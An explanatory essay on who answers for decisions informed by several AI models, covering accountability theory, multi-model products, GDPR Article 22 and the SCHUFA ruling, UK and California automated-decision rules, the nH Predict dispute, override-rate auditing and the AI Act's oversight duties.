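# Who answers for a decision based on several AI outputs, and how that person explains it

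## What it means to answer for a decision informed by several AI systems

People at work increasingly put the same question to more than one AI system. A lender might ask three models about one loan application, or an analyst might have two research the same company. The answers differ in places, and a person then has to decide what to do. Answering for that decision means being the person others can ask to explain it, without being able to pass the question on to a machine.

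The practice has no settled name. Software companies sell it as a "model council". Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning, Verification, and Decision Making* (2026) uses "AI council" more loosely, for a prompt or workflow that puts one question to several AI perspectives, such as a skeptic, a citation checker and a final synthesizer. A single model can fill all of these roles. A *panel* is, more strictly, a set of separate AI systems that all receive the same question.

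### The basic terms, and a loan

In an invented case, a small firm asks its bank for a loan of 80,000 euros, and one officer must decide. The officer asks three AI models whether to approve the loan. Two recommend approval. The third recommends refusal because a single customer accounts for 60% of the firm's revenue.

An *AI output* is anything a model returns, such as a score, a one-line recommendation or a long report. A *dissent* is an output that differs from most of the panel's outputs, so the recommendation to refuse is a dissent. An output counts as *advice* only if the officer is free, equipped and expected to reject it. An officer who is formally allowed to overrule the models but has never seen the firm's accounts is free to reject their outputs but not equipped to. An officer whose manager treats every departure from the models as a fault is hardly expected to reject any output.

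The *decision* is the choice that takes effect and changes someone's position, here the approval or refusal that the bank sends to the firm. The three models' recommendations change nothing for the firm by themselves. But if the bank's software paid out automatically whenever two of the three models agreed, their vote would be the decision and the officer would have no part in it.

Responsibility, accountability and liability have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. *Responsibility* is the loosest term. The officer is responsible for the loan because deciding on it is the officer's job, even if nobody ever asks about it. *Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay, make repairs or bear punishment for harm or a breach.

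Having to explain a decision to superiors is separate from legal liability for it. Suppose a bank's loan officer approves a loan and the firm goes bankrupt. The officer's superiors may want a long explanation even though nobody broke the law or owes damages. If the bank instead refuses the loan on a ground that the law forbids, it may have to pay compensation even if those superiors are satisfied with the officer.

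### Accountability as a relationship

The definition of accountability comes in substance from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. Bovens was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained of "accountability deficits" while using the word "accountability" for almost anything good about government. He defined it more precisely, as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences.

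Accountability works in stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and, after a failure, usually has to justify it as well. The forum then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and finally passes judgment. Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should include the possibility of a penalty, since some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes it because he thinks the possibility of a penalty, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes a real account from information that someone merely volunteers. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because an ombudsman in many countries can get a wrong put right without any formal power to punish, and partly because forums sometimes reward the people they examine.

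The definition is deliberately narrow, and what it excludes matters when a decision draws on several AIs. Transparency alone does not qualify. An officer who attaches all three AI reports to the loan file has been open about them but has not yet justified the decision to anyone. Consulting three models, or thirty colleagues, does not qualify either, because it happens before the decision, and accounting for a decision happens afterwards.

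Bovens points out that people who expect hard questions adjust their conduct in advance. An officer who knows that a superior will ask about the dissent has good reason to look into that customer before signing.

Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, the quality people praise when they call an official accountable. A conscientious officer may well have the virtue, but the bank also needs a mechanism that works when the officer is careless.

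A bank officer who refuses a loan probably answers to several forums at once. Public institutions are in a similar position. Bovens counts at least five kinds of forum for them (political, legal, administrative, professional and social) and calls the resulting trouble the problem of many eyes, because each forum wants different information and applies its own standards. A court would ask whether the refusal was lawful, while an auditor would care more about whether the officer followed the lending policy. An explanation that satisfies one might not satisfy the other.

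Forums have the opposite difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. From outside an organisation it is hard to work out who contributed what to a result. He describes four ways for a forum to deal with it:

- It can hold the organisation as a whole to account.
- It can go to the person at the top, who then questions the people below.
- It can pick any member to answer for everyone, which Bovens thinks suitable only in special circumstances, such as a small cabinet.
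- It can judge each person by their own contribution, which he considers morally far more adequate than blaming people for their rank or membership.

A panel of AI systems adds to the hands. Companies built the models, somebody at the bank chose them, and somebody wrote the question. This is a large part of the case for having one *accountable person*, a named human who makes the decision and must answer for it. (Some proposals call this person a "governor" when the job is to accept, reject or send back the outputs of several AIs.)

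### Why a model cannot be the actor

Could one of the models answer for the loan instead? Bovens says an actor can be an individual or an organisation, and does not discuss software. A present-day AI model meets some of his conditions but not others.

A model does fairly well on some of them. It can produce an explanation on request and answer follow-up questions for as long as anyone asks them, and people can pass judgement on it. But the explanation is a new output, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model arrived at the earlier one.

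The model poorly meets the obligation and consequences requirements of accountability. It has no duty to the applicant and holds no office from which one could arise. It has no money for a fine, no licence to lose and no career to ruin. The bank can stop using it and the maker can retrain it, but the bank or the maker bears the consequences, so the accountable actor is again an organisation.

A company can answer for a decision, although it isn't a human being, because it has legal status, property that a court can seize, and directors who can attend a hearing. An AI model today has none of these. The obstacle is therefore institutional, and legislators could perhaps remove it one day by giving software a legal status and a fund to pay claims from. Until then, a forum that accepted a model as the actor could question it but couldn't enforce a judgement against it. Philosophers worry about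 a "responsibility gap" of roughly this kind, in which harm occurs and nobody can properly answer for it.

### How people obtain several outputs

The simplest method needs no special product. The officer pastes the loan file into one chat service, reads the answer, and then does the same with the next. This is slow and easy to do badly. The officer may word the question differently each time, or give one model a document that another didn't get. They may also anchor on the first answer, letting it influence how they read the rest; Duke University lists less anchoring among the benefits of a well-designed council. An advantage of asking one by one is that the officer reads each answer in full, without software first sorting the differences into important and unimportant.

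Side-by-side tools send one question to several models at once and show the answers next to each other, so the question doesn't drift from one model to the next. The reader still has to compare the answers, and may have several long reports to get through in little time.

In other tools, a *judge model* does part of the comparing. This is an AI system that compares or merges the panel's outputs before the person reads them. Microsoft and the AI search company Perplexity each launched a product in early 2026 that keeps the separate answers and adds a judge model's summary.

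Perplexity announced its Model Council on 5 February 2026. According to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*, the user selects three models, which answer the same question independently. Perplexity's "synthesiser" then reviews the answers and produces a table showing where they agree, where they differ and which points are found in only one. The user can still open every answer in full. LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026) lists GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 among the models available at launch. The company suggested using the feature for investment research, complex decisions and fact-checking, which is close to the bank officer's situation. It first offered the feature only on the web to Max subscribers, and indicated that Pro subscribers might get it later.

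Microsoft's version, called Council or Model Council, is part of Researcher, the research agent in its Copilot assistant. A Microsoft employee posting as gauravanand (2026) described it on 30 March in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*. Council runs one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model simultaneously, and each writes a complete report with its own citations. A judge model then evaluates both reports and writes a cover letter that summarises the key findings, notes where the reports agree or diverge (including differences of size, framing or interpretation) and identifies what each one contributes alone. If the two models disagree about a loan, there is no majority, so the officer has to read their reasons.

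Microsoft launched a second feature, Critique, on the same day, and the two are easy to confuse. Business Standard's *Microsoft unveils AI upgrades, rolls out Copilot Cowork to early users* reported at the time that in Critique, OpenAI's GPT generates the response and Anthropic's Claude reviews it before the user sees it. Any disagreement between the models therefore happens before the user receives the single, improved report.

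Microsoft's post gives performance figures for Critique but not for Council. On DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks, Researcher with Critique scored 7 points above the best system in the benchmark's original paper. A similar score for Council would be limited evidence of its value, because DRACO grades reports, and Council's value depends on what a person does after reading two of them.

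Council's release has been slow. In August 2026 it was still limited to members of Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, according to the company's help page. By then Microsoft (2026) had moved the general availability date from July to December, and in September Microsoft's *AI at Work Roadmap* still listed Council as in development. By 4 December the highlights on Microsoft's roadmap page no longer included it. Microsoft removes features from the roadmap when it releases, cancels or postpones them, so the omission could mean any of these.

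Some products go further than a summary and merge the answers. Foroudian's promotional article *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* (November 2026) describes a mobile app that can combine responses from OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's models. The app flags disagreements and tries to reduce invented facts by accepting only information that the models' consensus supports. This is a sensible way to filter out a made-up statistic, but it could do real damage in the loan case. If only one model's report mentions the customer behind 60% of the revenue, a strict consensus rule would discard the most useful sentence in the three reports.

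### What changes when there are several sources

An officer who consults one model can follow or reject its recommendation, but when three models disagree, the officer has to choose which to believe, and that choice is part of the conduct the officer must account for. "The AI recommended it" is a weak justification even with one model, and when models disagree it is also incomplete, because another AI recommended the opposite.

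To choose well between conflicting outputs, the officer has to separate the facts in them from the judgements. In the loan case, the dissent includes the fact that one customer supplies 60% of the revenue, which the officer can check against the firm's accounts without using a model. The dissent's conclusion that this makes the loan too risky is a judgement, and it depends on things like the length of the customer's contract and how much risk the bank wants to carry. A count of two against one doesn't show whether the fact is correct or the judgement is sound. It also doesn't show whether the approving models failed to account for the customer or accounted for it and rated the risk as tolerable, which the officer can find out only by reading the full answers.

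Other people help determine which AI systems the officer can consult. At a firm that uses Researcher, for example, an administrator must allow Anthropic's models before Claude can be used, according to Microsoft's help page. The person who will answer for the decision should at least know who chose the systems.

Explaining the result gets harder as well. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a more recent scholarly treatment, describes the actor's first step as meeting a "reason-giving requirement". When the officer follows a single model's advice, at least one text gives reasons for the result, good or bad. With a panel, there may be no such text. If the officer approves the loan, the two favourable outputs may not answer the point about the customer. If the officer refuses, most of the panel argued for approval. The officer might also do something no model proposed, such as lending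 a smaller sum or asking for security, and would then have to write the reasons from scratch. A judge model's summary doesn't supply the missing reasons, because describing how three outputs differ doesn't justify preferring one of them.

Another risk is that agreement between systems looks like proof. The makers rather encourage this. Perplexity advertised a "higher-confidence answer", and Microsoft, in a roadmap entry, promises greater confidence in high-stakes decisions. But a reader can become more confident without becoming more likely to be right. LeBigData warned at the launch of Perplexity's tool that when several models converge, the result can seem more reliable than it is. Thomson Reuters says in a company blog post that the most important research findings on systems of several AIs concern the danger of agreement. One reason for caution is that different models can make the same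 mistakes on the same cases (correlated errors), and three matching answers are then much weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

If the loan officer had asked only the two models that recommended approval, the panel would have been unanimous, but the firm would still have depended on one customer for 60% of its revenue.

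## Telling advice from a decision the AI has in effect made

A loan officer's signature on a refusal is poor evidence that the officer made the decision. The officer may have read three AI outputs and spent an hour on the applicant's accounts before signing, or may have signed the same letter after ten seconds. The applicant can't tell which happened, and often the bank can't either.

In the EU, the UK and California, an organisation takes on extra duties when a machine makes an important decision about a person, so lawmakers and judges have had to find ways to tell a machine's advice from a decision it has in effect made. The EU's highest court looked at how strongly the outcome depends on the machine's output, while California's regulator concentrates on what the human reviewer knows, does and has the power to change.

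### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Only individuals have this right, so it would cover the 80,000-euro loan if the borrower were a sole trader but not if the borrower were a limited company. Using three models and a judge model instead of a single model makes no difference, because it is all automated processing.

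If "solely" is read literally, an organisation could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to approve each automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. This was the first time the Court had interpreted Article 22, as the legal site Verfassungsblog noted in 2023.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

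This is a clear example of the "it was only advice" defence, and the judges rejected it. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but they read the word broadly enough to include a score, because Article 22 also covers acts that affect a person significantly without changing their legal position. Calculating the score was automated because it was a form of *profiling*, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. To establish that the score significantly affected people, the judges relied on the German court's finding that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. They concluded that producing a score that plays such a "determining role" is already a decision under Article 22, even though a different company sends the refusal.

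Part of their reasoning was practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't owe the applicant any special explanation of the score, because it wouldn't have made the decision. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because a bank generally doesn't know how it was calculated.

A decision that falls under Article 22 is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can at least give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

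The ruling has limits as a general test. The judges set no percentage for "determining", and they left the German court to establish whether the score had played that role for OQ, as MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains. The case also involved two organisations, so the ruling gives little help when a bank runs its own panel and both produces the output and sends the refusal. The hard question then is how much an employee must do before the decision stops being "solely" automated. The ruling is more useful on labels, because it shows that an output called preparatory can still be the decision if the next person nearly always goes along with it.

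The German court's finding concerned low scores. A bank may refuse nearly everyone with a low score but carefully check applicants with good scores, and an overall figure for how often staff follow the AI's recommendations would not show this difference. An auditor should separately measure how often staff follow recommendations to refuse.

Article 22 may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop the Commission's changes to the article's structure. A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would make the contract exception easier to use by clarifying that a company could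 rely on it even if a human could have made the decision. That would affect when full automation is lawful, but not how to tell whether a human decided.

The governments agreed their position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Parliament was still discussing the package in November, when *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* appeared. For now, the existing text and the SCHUFA ruling remain the law.

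### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that the UK kept after Brexit. Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The change came into force on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*.

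In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the UK's move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. A British lender whose officers approve the AI's output without reviewing it therefore faces less legal risk than a German lender whose officers do the same. Erskine-Fox notes that the change doesn't apply to earlier decisions.

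The distinction depends almost entirely on the word "meaningful", which Parliament left mostly undefined. The law does require anyone assessing human involvement to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (*Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules*). Much of the rest has to come from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and other guidance. The regulator published a draft of its guidance on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector technology office with the law firm Shoosmiths, warns against token review and calls for review that is timely, meaningful and competent.

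*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended by Parliament, sets similar rules for law enforcement, which also cover reconsidered decisions. Anyone assessing human involvement in reconsidering a decision must consider how far the new decision also relies on profiling. This would count against an official who handled a complaint by asking a fourth model and signing its answer. Under the same rules, a minister can declare by regulation that a described type of case does or doesn't have meaningful human involvement, so part of the definition could change without a new Act.

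### California's definition

California's rules apply to "automated decisionmaking technology", meaning technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which wrote the rules, confirmed in its *FSOR Appendix B* that this includes technology that uses AI. A business "substantially replaces" human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

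The regulations, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), count a review as human involvement only if the reviewer meets three requirements. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, must analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This test is the most detailed of the three and the easiest to turn into a checklist, but businesses can also use it to avoid the rules entirely. An early CPPA draft covered any tool that a person "relies upon to make a decision", which would have included most panels. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, the final version excludes decisions made with qualifying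 human involvement. A business therefore has more reason to write impressive job descriptions for its reviewers than to look closely at their work. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect relatively "high-up" staff to do the reviewing, since reviewers need training and explicit authority.

The CPPA's board and the state's Office of Administrative Law have approved the regulations, which give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

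### What the person needs

The three laws point to much the same conditions for calling an AI output advice. The person deciding needs authority to depart from the output, an understanding of what it means, other information to check it against, and time.

An auditor at the bank should check what an officer has to do to disagree with the AI. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a two-page memo and a manager's countersignature, the officer has less authority in practice than the job description gives them.

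To understand an output, an officer needs to know what it measures, but not how a neural network works. A score of 0.7 might be a probability of repayment or a rank among applicants, and an officer who doesn't know which can't sensibly reject it. Other information, such as the firm's accounts, also matters, because an officer with only the three outputs can compare them with one another but can't check them against the firm itself.

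None of the three tests sets a minimum review time, but their other requirements imply one, since nobody can analyse a loan file in ten seconds. The bank's timestamps will often show how long the officer had the file open.

California's list leaves out the expectation that people will reject bad outputs. An employee can meet every condition on the list and still follow every recommendation because employees who don't lose their jobs. Reporters found something close to this in American nursing-home care.

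### The nH Predict dispute

nH Predict is software for planning care after a hospital stay. Its maker, naviHealth, became part of the insurance group UnitedHealth in 2020. The Hospitalist, summarising a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, describes how the patients' lawyers say it works. The software takes a patient's diagnosis, age and living situation, compares them with a database of 6 million patients, and estimates the length of stay and a target discharge date. The dispute is about whether that date also became the date on which the insurer stopped paying.

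Ross and Herman, reporters at the medical news site STAT, obtained records about a patient named Walter, whose insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired naviHealth to manage nursing-home care. The algorithm's estimate for her was 16.6 days. Two days before payment was denied, a naviHealth medical director cited that estimate when asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's coverage criteria. Security Health Plan declined to answer STAT's questions.

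A doctor who cites an estimate may still have used their own judgment, and this one also gave a clinical reason, the patient's recovery. The staff targets are stronger evidence that the algorithm in effect made the decision. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database on STAT's findings, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. Managers who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. One of them, Lynch, told STAT that the company fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

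For a stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. STAT's summary of the series for the Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*, describes the 1% as an overall target, so a case manager could perhaps let one patient stay longer and compensate by shortening other patients' stays, though that would be a poor reason to send anyone home.

UnitedHealth and naviHealth reject this account. They repeatedly told STAT that the algorithm was "merely a guide". A naviHealth spokesperson, Aaron Albright, told KFF Health News that the company doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions. He said it is meant to help patients and facilities plan the discharge, and that its predictions "are estimates only". The company also said the lawsuit had no merit.

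Even if all of that is true of the tool's design, it may not explain the targets. An estimate works as an instruction, whatever the company calls it, if a manager can lose their job for departing from it.

The physicians are harder to classify. They had medical training and the formal power to disagree, and presumably they could read the patient's records, so on paper they come close to meeting California's definition. Yet they deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time, according to *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024). The reported targets applied to case managers, not to physicians. But if case managers prepared the files, they had probably shaped each case, with their own jobs at risk, before any physician saw it.

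The most useful evidence would be how often payment stopped near the predicted date when the patient's own doctors wanted a longer stay. A close match between predicted and actual stays across all patients wouldn't show whether the tool was in effect deciding, because the match could come from an accurate tool or from staff who made the stays fit the estimates. Once a company orders its staff to make stays match the predictions, a close match no longer shows that the predictions were accurate. Appeals are a weak check too, since only 0.2% of policyholders appeal a denial, according to The Hospitalist.

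In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the patients' claims in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* but let the contract claims go ahead. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims, so the court could examine whether they had. The judge did not rule at that stage on whether the algorithm had in effect made those decisions.

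### Counting overrides

The *override rate*, the share of AI recommendations that a person does not follow, is easy to calculate from a log but means very little without a second number. This is true even when the rate is zero, which naturally leads others to suspect that the person isn't deciding.

Suppose a reviewer handles 1,000 recommendations and overrides 4 of them, or 0.4%. An independent audit later finds that 100 of the recommendations were wrong. Even if all 4 overrides corrected wrong recommendations, the reviewer caught only 4% of the errors and approved the other 96. If two of the overrides reversed good recommendations, the reviewer caught only 2% of the errors and added two new ones.

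If the reviewer again makes four overrides, but with a better tool, the audit might find only five wrong recommendations. The four overrides could then be excellent work if each corrected an error, because the reviewer would have caught 80% of the errors without reversing a good recommendation.

| | 100 wrong recommendations | 5 wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in 1,000 cases | 4 | 4 |
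| Override rate | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Most errors the reviewer can have caught | 4 (4%) | 4 (80%) |
| Fewest errors the reviewer can have missed | 96 | 1 |

If the audit finds *E* wrong recommendations and the reviewer made *O* overrides, the share of errors caught is at most *O*/*E*, or 100% if *O* is larger. But even with the better tool, the four overrides might all have reversed correct recommendations, in which case the reviewer caught no errors. To find the true share, the auditor has to check each override against the audit's finding on that case.

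A high override rate can mislead just as badly. If 100 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who overrode 200 at random would look independent, but would catch about 20 errors and reverse about 180 good recommendations. The bank would then end up with about 260 wrong decisions if each case is a yes or no, compared with 100 if it had followed every recommendation.

Counting the wrong recommendations takes the most work. The errors the reviewer missed are among the 996 cases where the reviewer agreed with the tool, so an audit of overrides alone will never find them. The auditor has to sample the agreed cases as well, and should decide each one from the file before looking at the AI output, because the same text may otherwise sway both the reviewer and the auditor. With loans, the bank can see whether approved borrowers repay but never learns whether refused applicants would have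 repaid, so the auditor has to judge refusals on their reasoning.

A bank could also slip some recommendations it knows are wrong into the queue, count how many the officers catch, and stop the rest before they take effect. This measures the catch rate directly, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

When the bank uses a panel of models, it must first decide what counts as an override. If two models recommend approval and one recommends refusal, any decision by the officer will go against at least one of them. Overrides are easiest to define when the panel is unanimous or when a judge model has issued a single recommendation.

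### When the officer reads only a merged text

An officer in a hurry may read only the judge model's summary, even in a tool like Microsoft's Council that keeps the full reports. A tool that merges the answers may show only the summary. Suppose the judge model condenses the three outputs on the 80,000-euro loan into one paragraph that recommends approval and mentions a "somewhat concentrated" customer base. That paragraph omits both the 60% figure and the recommendation to refuse.

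The officer can understand the paragraph and still has the authority to say no, but has lost information. If the officer also reads the firm's accounts, they will probably find the dominant customer there, and the merged text is still advice, though worse advice than the three reports. But if the officer reads only the merged text, the judge model has already chosen between approval and refusal, and the officer doesn't know there was a choice to make.

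The SCHUFA case did not involve a panel or judge model, so the CJEU's ruling applies here only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. A bank would struggle to defend the merged text as mere preparation if its officers followed it in almost all cases. The judges' worry about explanations also applies, because an officer who never saw the dissent can't tell the applicant why the bank discounted it. California's definition creates a similar problem. It requires the reviewer to analyse other relevant information, and the bank would find it hard to argue that an unread recommendation to refuse, stored on its own server, is irrelevant.

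Somebody at the bank or the software company also wrote the judge model's instructions. If the judge model is told to recommend whatever most of the models support, the panel becomes a majority vote, but if it is told to list every difference and recommend nothing, the officer still makes the choice. Whoever chooses between those instructions may affect more loans than any single officer does.

The bank can test how much merging the outputs affects officers' decisions. It could take past cases in which the panel split, give some officers only the merged text and others the full outputs, and compare their decisions. If the officers who see the dissent refuse noticeably more loans, the judge model has in effect been deciding some of those cases.

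## Naming the person who answers

The bank should name the person who answers for the 80,000-euro loan before any model processes the file. Several people could plausibly fill that role, from the officer who signs the letter to whoever wrote the judge model's instructions. If the bank waits until the loan goes bad to choose among them, it will be tempted to pick whoever is most junior or has already left.

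### Making the appointment

The best person to answer for the decision is usually the most junior one who can both reject the AIs' recommendations and change the outcome for the applicant. Someone more senior has more power but probably won't read the firm's accounts, and an AI specialist may understand the models but know little about lending. If the loan officer can lend only 50,000 euros without approval, the manager who approves larger loans is the decision-maker here and has to read the outputs too.

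The bank should put the person's powers in writing, partly for that person's protection. An invented appointment might read:

> The officer decides on business loans of up to 100,000 euros. The officer may reject any AI output, send a question back to the models or decide without them, and needs nobody's signature to do so. The officer may take any file out of the AI process at once. If the models seem to be failing on many files, the officer phones the head of lending, who can switch them off the same day.

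Rejecting an output and stopping the process are separate powers. Suppose one model starts reading revenue figures given in thousands of euros as if they were in single euros. The officer can fix this one file by ignoring the model, but colleagues may have forty more files with the same error. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements*, a compliance guide, warns that a halt procedure is ineffective if it has to pass through three levels of management. It also recommends testing the procedure before the system goes into service, which takes little effort but is easy to forget.

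The bank could test an officer's competence by giving them some old files on which the panel split and asking for a decision with reasons. An officer who approves because "two out of three said yes" isn't ready to answer for a real loan. A certificate from a half-day AI course is weak evidence of competence.

The officer should then receive every output in full, along with the accounts and the lending policy. The bank should also tell the officer when a supplier updates a model, because what the officer has learned about the old version's mistakes may no longer apply.

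Finally, the bank should specify in the appointment who will question the officer. The officer's manager is a poor choice as the only questioner, because the manager may have caused the mistake by setting too fast a pace of work. The bank's credit-risk team has less reason than the manager to protect lending volumes.

### One name, two names or none

Some organisations prefer two signatures. Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations* lists a similar requirement in the EU's AI Act. When an organisation uses certain AI systems to identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Double-checking suits a match because it is either right or wrong, and a second person can check it from scratch.

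The value of a second reviewer depends on whether the two check independently and stay careful. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 30% of the models' mistakes. Two such reviewers, working separately and making unrelated errors, would both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the second simply signs whatever the first has signed, the pair still misses 30%. If each relaxes because the other is there, and so misses 60%, together they miss 36% (0.6 × 0.6), more than one careful reviewer would miss alone.

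Joint sign-off also lets each person say they relied on the other. That may not protect either of them, as lawyers who jointly signed court filings with AI-invented cases have found. The bank can keep the second reader without making the decision joint. The officer decides, the second reader answers for having checked the file independently, and any disagreement goes to the head of lending under a written rule.

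The bank could also name nobody and answer only as an organisation. There is a decent case for this, since the bank has the money to compensate people, it controls purchasing and staffing, and a junior employee is harder to scapegoat if no document names one. But explaining why a dissent was discounted takes a person who remembers the reason. If nobody is named, when an applicant asks, managers will search the login records for whoever had the file open, and that person may never have known they were responsible for explaining the decision.

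Holding only the organisation accountable therefore works better for compensating people than for explaining the decision. The best arrangement is for the bank to name one person to answer for the decision, while the bank itself answers for the conditions in which that person made it.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides human oversight between two articles. Article 14 covers the design of *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes AI for judging a person's creditworthiness. These systems must be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay alert to their tendency to trust the system too much.

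Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The overseer therefore can't be a company or a piece of software. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which has the same wording.

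That version includes the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July while governments were still negotiating the data protection part. The AI part postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A bank that uses AI for credit scoring therefore has about a year left to prepare. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, the duties would cover a loan to a sole trader but not to a limited company.

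Meeting Article 26 doesn't by itself give the bank an accountable person. The article covers oversight of a system, so a bank could appoint three people to watch the software's performance while someone else signs the loans. It also doesn't specify whom the overseers must answer to. The third paragraph of *Article 26* leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources for oversight, which is reasonable given how much organisations differ, but this leaves the hardest part of the appointment to the bank. Many do it badly, and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

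Under Article 25, a deployer that puts a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use its maker did not intend can become a *provider*, with the much heavier duties of a system's maker. A bank might become one without anyone having decided to, if its officers use three ordinary chatbots as a panel, pasting in sole traders' files and asking whether to lend. The person who permitted the chatbots should answer for that, rather than the officers who used them.

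### The UK's Senior Managers regime

British financial regulation comes closer to naming individuals. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators struggled to hold senior bankers personally to account, partly because responsibility inside banks was unclear. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016, requires firms to write down what each senior manager is responsible for. FD Capital, a recruitment firm, explains in its guide *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* that the regulator can hold a manager personally liable if the firm breaks a rule in the manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This applies to AI in that area even if the manager's written responsibilities don't mention it.

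No senior role exists specifically for AI. According to DLA Piper's *Financial Services in Focus*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, expects the heads of operations and risk to answer for technology in larger firms. Other senior managers answer for the AI used in their own areas. A panel that advises on loans could therefore involve at least three senior managers, and the bank has to settle which of them answers for what.

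None of the three will have read the 80,000-euro file. The regime identifies who answers for how a bank lends, and leaves the bank to decide who answers for an individual loan. *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), a law firm article on Mondaq, predicts that the FCA will ask who oversees the models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. The officer who decides on the loan may be neither of these people, so the bank could need to name three people.

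In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and insurers, were not doing enough about the risks of AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the level of assurance the FCA expects from senior managers when AI causes harm. The FCA promised examples of good and poor practice but no new rules.

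In July the Mills Review, which the FCA's board had commissioned to examine the future of AI in retail finance, left the regime unchanged. Lawyers still expected some clarification for autonomous AI, according to Mondaq's *Report Issued By The Mills Review*.

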